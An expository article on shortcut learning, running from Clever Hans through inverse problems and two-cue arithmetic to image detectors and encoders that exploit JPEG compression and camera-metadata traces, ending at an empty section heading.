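# How learned systems can match a hidden target without using the intended inverse

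## What it means to recover a hidden target by the intended route

Many benchmarks in machine learning ask a model, a program fitted to examples, to produce a quantity x that the designers know but the model cannot see at test time. This hidden target might be the picture a person was viewing inside a brain scanner. A forward process, in this case the brain's response and the physics of the scanner, turns x into data y. The model trains on pairs (y, x), then gets new data without the targets and is scored on how close its output comes to the true x. Designers usually read a high score as a sign that the model has learned the intended inverse, the route from the data back to the target through the forward process. But data tend to contain other features that correlate with the target for unrelated reasons, and ordinary training doesn't stop a model from using them.

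### A horse that seemed to add

Psychologists met the same difficulty in an animal more than a century ago. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and some schoolteachers, concluded that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found out what the horse was doing, and he describes how in his book *Clever Hans*.

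The hidden target was the sum of two numbers, and the intended route was to add them and tap the total. Pfungst first tested the horse, Hans, when nobody present knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to tap the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right. The two men repeated every test once they knew the answer, and Hans got 29 out of 31 right. Tests using cards with numerals on them gave similar results. Hans was correct in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not.

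So Hans could not add, and whatever he was using came from the questioner. To find out which sense he relied on, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether he saw the questioner, and he was right in 18% of them. The blinders had to be large because Hans always strained to get the questioner into view. With an earlier, smaller pair, he may have peered round the edge in 39 of 108 trials, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual sign, as several observers had done after covering his eye badly.

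Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did this without knowing it, and onlookers who had not been told about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14; twenty-six trials of this kind came out the same way. If he merely stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping even though no question had been asked.

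Posture here was a correlate, a feature of the data that goes with the target in the cases at hand but is not part of the documented mechanism. A documented mechanism is a link between data and target that somebody can state in advance and check. For Hans it was the rules of addition; in other problems it is a law of physics or a visible sign of disease. Because people did not notice the head movement, it was also an opaque correlate, as are the traces that image compression leaves in a photograph's pixels. Hans got 90 to 100% right in series after series with questioners who knew the answers, but this score did little to show how he got them, and another thousand sums asked in the same way would have added nothing.

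### Why an ideal inverse also needs a prior

A sum has one right answer. Recovering a target from data is often less well behaved, and this matters for what one can fairly demand of a model. The usual way to write the forward process is

y = A(x) + n,

where A stands for the known physics and n for noise. In computed tomography (CT), x is a map of the tissue in a slice of the body, and A adds up x along the lines that the X-rays take. Computing y from x is routine. The way back is harder, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, explain with three conditions that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if it changes continuously with the data. Inverse problems typically break at least one of these. Deblurring a photograph breaks the continuity condition: blur shrinks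 fine detail almost to nothing, so undoing it multiplies the noise at that scale by an enormous factor.

Uniqueness fails more simply, when more than one answer fits the data. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 7. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 5, or 7.5 and -0.5. *Tomography for Plasma Imaging* (2025) points out that any linear problem with more unknowns than measurements (and no redundant measurements) has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. Knowing the forward process completely is not enough to choose among them.

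What can pick one is a prior, meaning what can be expected of the target before anyone looks at the data of the particular case. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x).

The left side is the probability of a target given the data. The first factor on the right comes from the forward process and measures how well a candidate x explains y. The second factor is the prior. If the two numbers that add up to 7 came from two fair dice, six pairs fit, and each has probability 1/6. If the first die is instead loaded to land on 6 half the time and on each other face one time in ten, the data and the forward process stay the same, but the pair (6, 1) now has probability 1/2 and each of the other five pairs has probability 1/10.

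Using a prior is therefore acceptable, and ignoring it can be a mistake. *Beyond Best-of-k* (2026) considers problems in which two images fit a measurement equally well but one is unrealistic, and describes a common failure of existing methods, which is to produce both about equally often. The opposite danger is relying too heavily on the prior where data are missing. In an example from Schönlieb and Shumaylov, a CT scanner covers only a limited range of angles, and a learned reconstruction method scores better on two standard measures of image quality even though it hallucinates parts of the picture.

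In the loaded-die example, a guesser who never hears the total and always names 6 for the first die is right 50% of the time, while one who makes the best possible use of the total is right about 58% of the time. Both rely on the prior, and their scores are close, but only the second guesser's answer changes with the total as addition requires. When the total is 4, for example, he doesn't name 6, because the first die can't be 6. Pfungst gave little weight to Hans's correct answers of 3 for a similar reason, since Hans tended to tap 3 under all sorts of conditions. The test of the intended route is therefore whether the model's output depends on y through the mechanism. An output can fail this test by ignoring the data or by depending on some part of the data that is unrelated to the forward process.

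### Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set misses them

The current vocabulary for models that rely on the wrong part of the data comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. More specifically, for a benchmark with a hidden target, a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a correlate of the target, scores well on the benchmark, and fails when the two are no longer correlated.

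Geirhos and colleagues reach their definition by narrowing the set of all possible rules. Some rules give the right answers only on the training examples. This is overfitting, and a test on fresh examples exposes it. Other rules also pass a test on fresh examples from the same source as the training set. These include the intended rule, which still works when conditions change, and shortcuts, which do not. In their toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. People would sort the pictures by shape. The network sorted them by location, though counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location stopped being informative.

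A test set from the same source cannot separate the shortcut from the intended rule. When the correlate is perfect, location and shape point to the same answer in every picture the source can produce, so the location rule and the shape rule always agree and score equally. A test set a hundred times larger only measures that score more precisely. When the correlate is imperfect, the two rules sometimes disagree, but the test only counts how often each is right under this source's own mixture of features, and the shortcut may score higher. Separating the rules requires cases in which the correlate and the target point to different answers, and the source supplies too few of these or none. The problem extends to models that train without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found such effects to be widespread among them, and notes that they typically escape the usual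 validation and appear as errors after deployment.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations in which a model can learn a shortcut. In the first, using the correlate raises the score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the marks could carry information that the photograph of the lesion lacked, so the best-scoring model had to use them. In the second, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so the training procedure has no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training. The models had equivalent scores on held-out data from the training source but behaved quite differently on tests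 designed to probe them. In this second situation, a developer may get the intended rule by luck and be unable to tell from the benchmark.

People also have to decide which rule is "intended". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey of the field, uses the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. A watery background is a correlate if the aim is to classify birds by appearance, but it would be the relevant feature, and plumage the correlate, if the aim were to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlates by where they come from. Waterbirds really are found on water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone collected the dataset. The signature will be gone from the next dataset, but the water will mostly remain, and people disagree about whether relying on such a stable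 correlate is a problem.

### Two cues for one target

A system can score well without following the intended rule, even when the mechanism is plainly visible in the data. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes in half of all cases. The data contain a mechanism cue that is right 90% of the time and a correlate that is right 95% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Given the true answer, the two cues' errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, both cues are right in 855, only the correlate is right in 95, only the mechanism cue is right in 45, and both are wrong in 5.

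The cues agree in 860 cases, and following them gives 855 correct answers. In the 140 cases where they conflict, the correlate is right in 95 and the mechanism cue in 45, so the most accurate rule always follows the correlate. That rule gets 855 + 95 = 950 cases right, or 95%. It gives the same answers as the correlate alone, so the mechanism cue never changes a decision. A model that used only the mechanism cue would score 90% on the benchmark, five points lower.

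To tell the rules apart, someone has to interfere with the cues. Replacing a cue by the toss of a coin gives these accuracies:

| Rule | Data as they come | Correlate randomised | Mechanism cue randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate only | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Mechanism cue only | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Most accurate rule | 95% | 50% | 95% |

On the untouched data, the correlate-only rule scores five points higher than the mechanism-only rule. When one cue is randomised, the gap between them is 40 or 45 points, depending on which cue it is. The first and third rows of the table are identical, so the most accurate rule cannot be distinguished by its decisions from one that does not use the mechanism at all.

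The mechanism cue does affect the best rule's probabilities. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives the general formula for two cues that are independent given the label, which is to add their log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the label's base rate (zero when yes and no are equally common). Adding log-odds means multiplying odds. The correlate alone gives odds of 19 to 1, and the mechanism cue alone gives 9 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, a probability of about 99%. When they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the correlate, or about 68%. A rule that used only the correlate would report 95% in both cases. Flipping the mechanism cue when the cues agree therefore lowers the best rule's confidence from 99% to 68% without changing its answer, so anyone who records only right and wrong answers will miss the change.

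Classifiers mostly learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. In the example, the loss is 0.199 with the correlate alone and 0.119 with both cues. Training therefore favours using the mechanism cue as well, even though this never improves accuracy, and a model may well end up with two usable routes to the target.

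Experiments with real networks give results close to the arithmetic. In a synthetic test in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a stable cue was correct 75% of the time in all the training and test data. An unstable cue was correct 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A small network with standard training scored 9.9% on the test set, almost exactly what it would have scored by always following the unstable cue.

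*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) did a similar test with images of handwritten digits. The labels indicated whether each digit was below 5, but the experimenters flipped a quarter of them, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while a network given the digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Following colour alone would have given 10% in the test environment, so the network trained on coloured digits must have used something else, presumably shape, for some of its decisions. This result is messier than the two-cue calculation, as expected when a network has to extract both cues from pixels.

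### The tests in plain terms

Randomising a cue is easy when the experimenter has built both cues. With real data, researchers use a few tests that approximate randomisation, most of which resemble something Pfungst did.

A partial-input test gives the model only the part of the input that should not be enough and measures how much of the score remains. Hans tapped the correct number even when Pfungst did not say it aloud, so the posture was enough without the question. In the two-cue example, a model that received only the correlate would still score the full 95%.

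In a mechanism-removal test, the experimenter takes a model trained on the complete input, destroys only the part of the input that carries the documented mechanism, and checks whether the output changes. This test corresponds to the last column of the table. If the output stays the same, the model's final decision did not depend on the removed part.

A correlate-swap test changes or randomises the correlate, leaves the mechanism intact, and checks whether the output changes. The sum of 3 and 4 that came out as 14 was such a test. The hard part is altering the correlate without altering the target. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a setting where this is certain by construction. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, from features computed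 on a sample of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values (which point is lower than which) and ignore their size. Stretching or squeezing the values while preserving their order therefore changes many of the features but leaves the algorithms' behaviour, and so the target, exactly the same.

A model with all the features reached an R² of 0.85 on the original functions, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On the stretched functions it fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both, so part of the 0.85 came from information that the algorithms never use. Tanaka and colleagues also tried computing the features from the ranks of the values. The score then stayed at 0.66 under stretching, but this version came last on the ordinary test among the three ways of computing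 features that they compared, so anyone choosing by that test would have rejected it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation that can be applied to swaps of this kind. One compares average scores on a shifted set of cases. The other, which they call a contrastive evaluation, modifies a single case and checks how its output changes, which can reveal patterns that an average hides.

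A held-out-group test keeps a whole category, source or family of cases out of training and then tests on it. For Hans, the held-out group would be questioners he had never worked with. Most people got no reaction from him. He responded more or less readily to about forty, but at first only von Osten and a Mr. Schillings got dependable answers. Pfungst noticed that when people failed with the horse, their head movements often came too early, too late or not at all. Pfungst befriended Hans and soon got answers as readily as those two men, and he made the same small movements as they did. A test with Pfungst as the only new questioner would have missed the horse's reliance on those movements, because leaving a group out exposes a correlate only if the correlate differs in that group.

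The forward check runs the known forward process on the model's output and compares the result with the data the model received, so it needs no new data. If the model outputs 3 and 4, the check adds them and tests whether the total is 7. An output that fails is inconsistent with the data, whatever its score on other measures. However, all six dice pairs that total 7 pass, and so would a correct pair that the model had memorised.

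A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given quantity from another model's internal activity. It can show that the quantity is present there, but not that the model's output depends on it. In the two-cue example, a probe could recover the mechanism cue from a network even if all of the network's decisions follow the correlate.

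## Image models that read compression and camera settings

A photograph's file usually carries tags that record the camera, the lens settings and the editing software. Deleting the tags leaves some of this information in place, because cameras and software also change the pixels. For example, an encoder for JPEG, the usual format for photographs, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. Larger numbers in the table make a smaller file and a rougher picture. The rounding leaves faint regularities in the pixels, which remain even if someone later saves the picture in a lossless format such as PNG. People don't notice these regularities at ordinary quality settings, which makes them a typical opaque correlate.

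### Detectors that sort by file format

A detector of AI-generated images is meant to distinguish them from camera pictures by the traces a generator leaves in the pixels. For example, some generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one, which leaves a grid-like pattern in the picture's frequency spectrum. But people usually collect the photographs and generated images that a detector learns from in different places and store them differently.

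Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, compared six datasets commonly used to train and test detectors. The generated images in all six were lossless PNGs, while the photographs in five were JPEGs. The sixth dataset stored its photographs as PNGs, but most had already been compressed as JPEGs, so the file names didn't reveal the difference. Image sizes also differed, since generators tend to produce images of a fixed size and most of the photographs came in many sizes.

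Grommelt and colleagues used GenImage, which combines the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a similar number of images from eight generators. They trained each detector, a standard image network called ResNet50, on one generator's images. Each detector was almost perfect on that generator and much worse on most of the others.

They then compressed the generated test images. Even at a JPEG quality of 95 out of 100, accuracy fell to 53.9%, averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, where guessing gives 50%. The detectors hardly ever mistook a photograph for a generated image, so this accuracy means they caught only about 8% of the generated images.

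This result may mean that the detectors learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign that an image is real. They may instead have learned genuine generator traces, which often lie in the fine detail that JPEG rounds away, so even a detector working as intended would fail.

To separate the two effects, Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs, which contain no generator traces to erase. They first gave uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ collection to the detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney, and it correctly classified 80.45% of them as real. With compression, the figure rose to 94.84% at quality 95, 98.93% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. If compression only erased generator traces, the figure would have stayed near 80%, so compression itself was pushing the detector towards the answer "real". The detector also used something besides compression, since a rule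 that treated every uncompressed image as generated would have got none of the uncompressed portraits right.

Image size was a second correlate. ResNet50 detectors resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels. A typical ImageNet photograph, at about 450 by 450, shrinks more than a generated image of 256 by 256, and the strength of the resizing traces can reveal the original size. Grommelt and colleagues checked this by testing detectors on photographs of different sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN, whose images measure 128 by 128, did well on most photographs but worse on very small ones. The Midjourney detector, trained on images of 1024 by 1024, did worse on large ones. They had to run this test on detectors retrained without the compression difference, because the original detectors classified photographs of every size almost perfectly from their JPEG traces, which hid the effect of size.

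The retraining itself was simple. Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs of JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. The new detectors coped much better with compressed test images, although heavy compression still hurt them:

| JPEG quality of test images | Accuracy after training on original files | Accuracy after training on quality 96 only |
|---|---|---|
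| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

They then removed the size difference too. They trained only on images from three generators that produce 512 by 512 output and on photographs of about that size, which cut the training set from around 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across all the generators still rose, from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a network with a different design. The test files differed slightly between the old and new detectors. The new detectors had never seen an uncompressed image, so they were given the PNGs compressed at quality 96. The old detectors scored lower even though their test files kept the format difference, which they could use.

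Accuracy fell in one case, as it should have, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, another generator with 512 by 512 output. The detectors had done very well on Wukong images before, but some of their apparent ability to recognise a new generator came from recognising its image size.

It is less clear why removing the compression difference should help with unfamiliar generators. Every part of GenImage had this difference, so a detector that relied on it should have transferred well between generators. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Without the easy cue, detectors may learn generator traces that are more robust and shared by more generators. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEG photographs may reproduce something like JPEG traces, and detectors trained with the compression difference may have learned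 to tell real JPEG traces from one generator's imitation of them.

### How a high AUC can mislead

Accuracy depends on where a developer sets the threshold between "real" and "generated". Many studies of detectors therefore report the area under a curve (AUC). For each threshold, the curve plots the share of generated images caught against the share of photographs wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. If two generated images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two photographs score 0.5 and 0.1, the generated image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

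An AUC thus depends on the photographs as much as on the generated images. If format and origin coincide in the test set, a detector that uses only format gets an AUC of 1. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) groups its results by the source of the photographs. DIRE, an earlier detector, had an AUC of 0.997 or higher with JPEG photographs from three collections, but 0.397 and 0.455, slightly worse than guessing, with uncompressed photographs from two others. The generators differed somewhat between the groups, and a fourth JPEG collection gave only 0.534, so compression does not explain every result. Still, the best version of the paper's own detector, which learns only from real photographs, had AUCs between 0.859 and 0.922 on all six collections.

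Two years later, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of several detectors on images with a similar bias, which a quick check would have missed. Half of the 2,000 faces were FFHQ photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN. Every file was a JPEG of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so neither format nor size separated the classes. After a reviewer's question, the researchers examined the quantisation tables of 250 files from each class. All the photographs they examined shared one table, and all the generated faces shared another, with much smaller numbers. Because a JPEG file stores its table in the header, a short program could sort these faces without reading any pixels.

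The best single detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on this set, but Singh and colleagues write that they cannot say how much of that score comes from generator traces. The detector, a version of the AIDE model, analyses fine-grained noise, which quantisation changes, though it doesn't read the header. Since it had not trained on these faces, compression could have helped it only if its earlier training had linked heavier compression with real photographs. That is possible, but nobody has measured it for this version.

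On a second set of 80 screenshots, the same detector's AUC was 0.4563, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.59. Two explanations fit this result. A detector of faces may fail on other subjects, or the screenshots may have caused the failure, because taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses real and generated pictures alike, which removes any compression difference the detector was using. Re-encoding all the faces with the same settings and scoring them again would help separate the explanations, but Singh and colleagues had not done this.

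Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, re-encoded the images they used to test detectors that are not trained on real and generated examples. These detectors therefore could not have learned a format difference from such examples. One of them passes an image through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds pictures, then measures how much the image has changed. Generated images tend to change less. On 1,500 images from GenImage, the AUC of one version rose from 0.740 to 0.762 when Zhou and Wang compressed every image at quality 50. Taken at face value, this would mean that damaging the images made generated ones easier to spot.

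The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not, so new compression affected the two classes differently. Zhou and Wang repeated the test after first encoding every file at quality 95. The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN. The photographs had still been through JPEG once more than the generated images, so the two classes' compression histories were closer but not identical. The AUC on undamaged images changed by no more than 0.01, so in this case the format bias had little effect on the headline score and a larger effect on the robustness claim.

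### Training the same detector with the bias reversed

A detector may lose accuracy on compressed images because compression removes the evidence it relies on, or because it treats compression itself as evidence. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) separates the two by recording how far and in which direction compression moves a detector's score, which runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated". If compression only hides the evidence, scores for photographs should rise and scores for generated images should fall, both towards the uncertain middle. If the detector treats compression as evidence, both sets of scores should move in the same direction.

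To check the method, they trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. The pictures were the same each time and only the compression differed. The table shows the average change in score when they compressed new images, over a range of quality levels:

| Compression in the training set | Change for photographs | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels for both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
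| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 |

Compressing a test image of any kind moved the detector's output towards "real" when only the photographs had JPEG traces in training, and towards "generated" when only the generated images had them. The loss of generator traces cannot explain this reversal, because compression does the same damage to a test image whichever detector examines it. This design goes further than the earlier test on portraits because the experimenters created the bias themselves and could reverse it. The usual robustness test compresses all the test images equally and records only accuracy, so these two detectors look much the same on it, although their mistakes run in opposite directions.

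Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on photographs that had never been compressed and generated images made to match them. They left out images from one generator, Adobe Firefly, because its PNG files had already been JPEG-compressed. Compression had the largest effect on AIDE, in a version trained on Stable Diffusion images. It lowered AIDE's scores by an average of 0.547 for photographs and 0.528 for generated images, yet accuracy and AUC both rose, so accuracy alone would have made the detector look robust. Scores cannot fall below 0, so the uncompressed photographs must have averaged at least 0.547, on the "generated" side of the scale. Compression corrected many of those errors, which more than made up for the generated images it pushed over to "real".

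B-Free was the most stable of the six detectors under JPEG compression. Its developers had produced its generated training images from the real ones so that the two classes would match. Its scores changed by +0.045 and −0.093 on average, though they changed more on generated images in a second test set. Ricker and colleagues also tested resizing, rotation and conversion to grey, and none of the six detectors was free of bias on all the transformations. A detector that labels an image "real" whenever it finds no generator traces will score generated images as closer to "real" once compression erases those traces, even if it has learned nothing about JPEG, so the change in the scores of photographs is a safer guide to bias.

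### Measuring compression and camera traces in general image models

Unlike detectors, networks that recognise birds and buildings don't need to examine faint traces of compression and camera settings, but many respond to them anyway. Engineers often build on an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called a representation. Pictures with similar content should get similar lists, so a developer can train a small classifier on the lists or compare them to find similar pictures.

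Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders with two kinds of measurement. For the first, which tested whether the metadata can be read from the representation, they processed ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen settings and trained a linear classifier, a simple kind of probe, to identify the setting from the representation. With some encoders, the classifier picked the correct JPEG compression level from six options more than 80% of the time. These encoders were trained to match pictures with captions, a group that includes OpenAI's CLIP.

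Testing for camera settings required more caution because they correlate with what is in the picture. For example, if bird photographers prefer long lenses, a classifier could infer the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues collected about 356,000 photographs with their tags from Flickr, kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, and covered the central 95% of each picture so that the encoders could no longer recognise its content. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time.

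A representation may contain such information without its having any effect on recognition, so the second measurement looks for an effect. It uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar representations and taking their most common class. Suppose the test picture shows a heron. In one condition, the experimenters give the heron and all the training pictures of herons the same compression, and everything else a different one. In the other, the test picture shares its compression with all the training pictures that are not herons, and the other herons have the different setting. The content is the same in both conditions. The difference between the two accuracies,

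Δ = |A(own class shares the setting) − A(other classes share the setting)|,

shows how far compression distracts the classifier from content. It is 0 if compression has no effect on the result. This is a correlate-swap test, and a demanding one, because each test picture needs its own version of the training set.

The camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given the smartphone picture of a scene, a search has to find the digital-camera picture of the same scene among many wrong ones. The researchers compare how often the search succeeds when the wrong pictures come from smartphones, like the query, and when they come from digital cameras. A gap between the two success rates means that the kind of camera affects which pictures the encoder treats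 as similar.

### Raising the correlation step by step

Why would a network trained to recognise objects keep track of compression? Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that compression helps a little with the training task, because pictures of some things tend to come from particular sources with particular settings. They began by measuring how strongly JPEG settings go with object classes in ImageNet, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

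V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))).

Here n is the number of pictures and k is the number of classes or settings, whichever is smaller. The quantity χ² adds up how far the number of pictures in each combination of class and setting departs from the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. V is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For example, if there are two classes of 100 pictures each, and two settings split one class 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, V is 0.2.

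The standard version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, had a V of 0.047, and a larger version with about 21,000 classes had 0.067. Both values are small. With only two classes and two settings, they would correspond to splits of about 52 to 48 and 53 to 47. But Stojnić and colleagues found that, for four network designs, the networks trained on the larger version contained more information about compression and cameras, and that these interfered with them more. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the two versions also differ in their pictures, classes and some details of training.

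The next experiment removes those differences. Stojnić and colleagues took the standard ImageNet and defined 22 compression settings by combining 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two ways of storing colour. They assigned one setting to each class at random. Then they recompressed every training picture, using the setting of its class with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The compression carries no information about the class at p = 0 and is fully determined by the class at p = 100%. V is roughly equal to p, so even a p of 10% gives a stronger correlation than either version of ImageNet has naturally. They trained a new ResNet50 for each of seven values of p.

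Even at p = 100%, the compression setting is a weak clue by itself. With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each setting, so guessing from the setting alone would be right about 2.2% of the time. The setting is useful because it rules out most of the alternatives, so a network that can't tell two similar birds apart by their plumage can often do so by the compression.

As p rose, a linear classifier could read the compression level more accurately from the network's representation. At p = 0, the classifier did little better than guessing, and worse than it did with a network trained on the unaltered photographs. Compression also interfered more with the networks as p rose. Since the photographs, class labels and training procedure stayed the same, the strength of the correlation is the natural explanation for the trend.

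The comparison with untouched ImageNet is harder to interpret. Compressing every picture at random removes the natural correlation, but it also trains the network on each class at many quality levels, which may itself teach it to ignore compression. Comparing networks trained at different values of p gives better evidence, because all of them were trained on recompressed pictures.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured each network's recognition accuracy on the original ImageNet test set and on a matched version for each p, in which they compressed the test pictures by the same rule as the training pictures. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on the matched sets but fell clearly on the original set, where a weak correlation had caused no visible drop. A developer whose test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures would therefore have seen accuracy rise steadily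 and missed the decline on the original pictures.

Networks trained with a stronger link between JPEG compression and class also revealed more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture (the width of the lens opening), which the experimenters had not tied to the classes. These networks appear to have become more sensitive to faint pixel traces in general. Measurements inside the networks also suggest this. In every network examined, compression was easy to read after two of the five blocks of layers. Towards the output, it became harder to read in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but even easier in one trained with a strong correlation between compression and class.

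The main pattern also held for two vision transformers, which have a different design from the other networks. It held again when Stojnić and colleagues tied image resizing, instead of compression, to the classes. In another variation, they tied compression completely to some classes and left it random for the rest. This seemed to affect the networks more than a partial link across all classes, which suggests that a few classes from one unusual source may be enough to cause problems.

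### Camera settings in pictures with captions

Caption-trained encoders learn from captions instead of class labels, but both describe what is in a picture. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million pictures that still had their camera tags. The pictures came from Re-LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images with captions. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found plausible links between topics and camera settings. For instance, photographs of football were taken with longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Like the link between waterbirds and water, this one will probably hold in another dataset too.

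They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, in which V between topics and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they chose pictures to concentrate each combination of settings on a few topics, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. These values are not comparable with those for JPEG in ImageNet, because the settings and numbers of categories differ. A ResNet50 trained on the subset with the strongest correlation was the most easily distracted by metadata and the worst at recognising content. The one trained on the subset with the weakest correlation was the best at recognising content and tended to be the least distracted.

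The accuracy of a linear classifier at predicting the metadata did not follow such a clear order. This experiment is also weaker than the JPEG experiment because the three networks were given different photographs. Choosing photographs by topic and camera changes more than the correlation between topic and camera, even if the overall mix of topics stays similar. However, the trend in distraction also appeared with two other network designs.

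### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on ordinary ImageNet, without any added correlation. The first randomly changes the pictures' colours during training, turns some pictures grey and blurs some. The second adds a single linear layer to a finished encoder and trains it in alternation with a classifier that predicts the compression setting from the layer's output. The layer learns to make this classifier fail while keeping each representation close to the original.

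| Remedy | Compression level read correctly | Recognition accuracy | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Changes during training | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The figures are for a ResNet50, and the last three columns give the difference in percentage points between the two conditions of the distraction test. Each remedy reduced every kind of distraction and lowered accuracy by about one point. The added layer was trained only against JPEG settings, yet it also reduced distraction by resizing and by the camera, which fits the earlier sign that the networks respond to faint traces in general. Even with both remedies, the compression level remained partly readable, since guessing among the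 six levels would give 16.7%, but it hardly affected recognition any longer.

If the traces act as a shortcut, removing them should help most when conditions change. The random changes during training raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test set of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on one of sketches. These gains are hard to attribute to removing the traces, because training on grey pictures also clearly helps a network with pencil drawings. The added layer gives better evidence, since its training involved only JPEG settings. It improved results on altered test sets for many encoders, mostly those most sensitive to metadata, and sometimes lowered them for encoders that had not been sensitive.

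### A shortcut for one task and a signal for another

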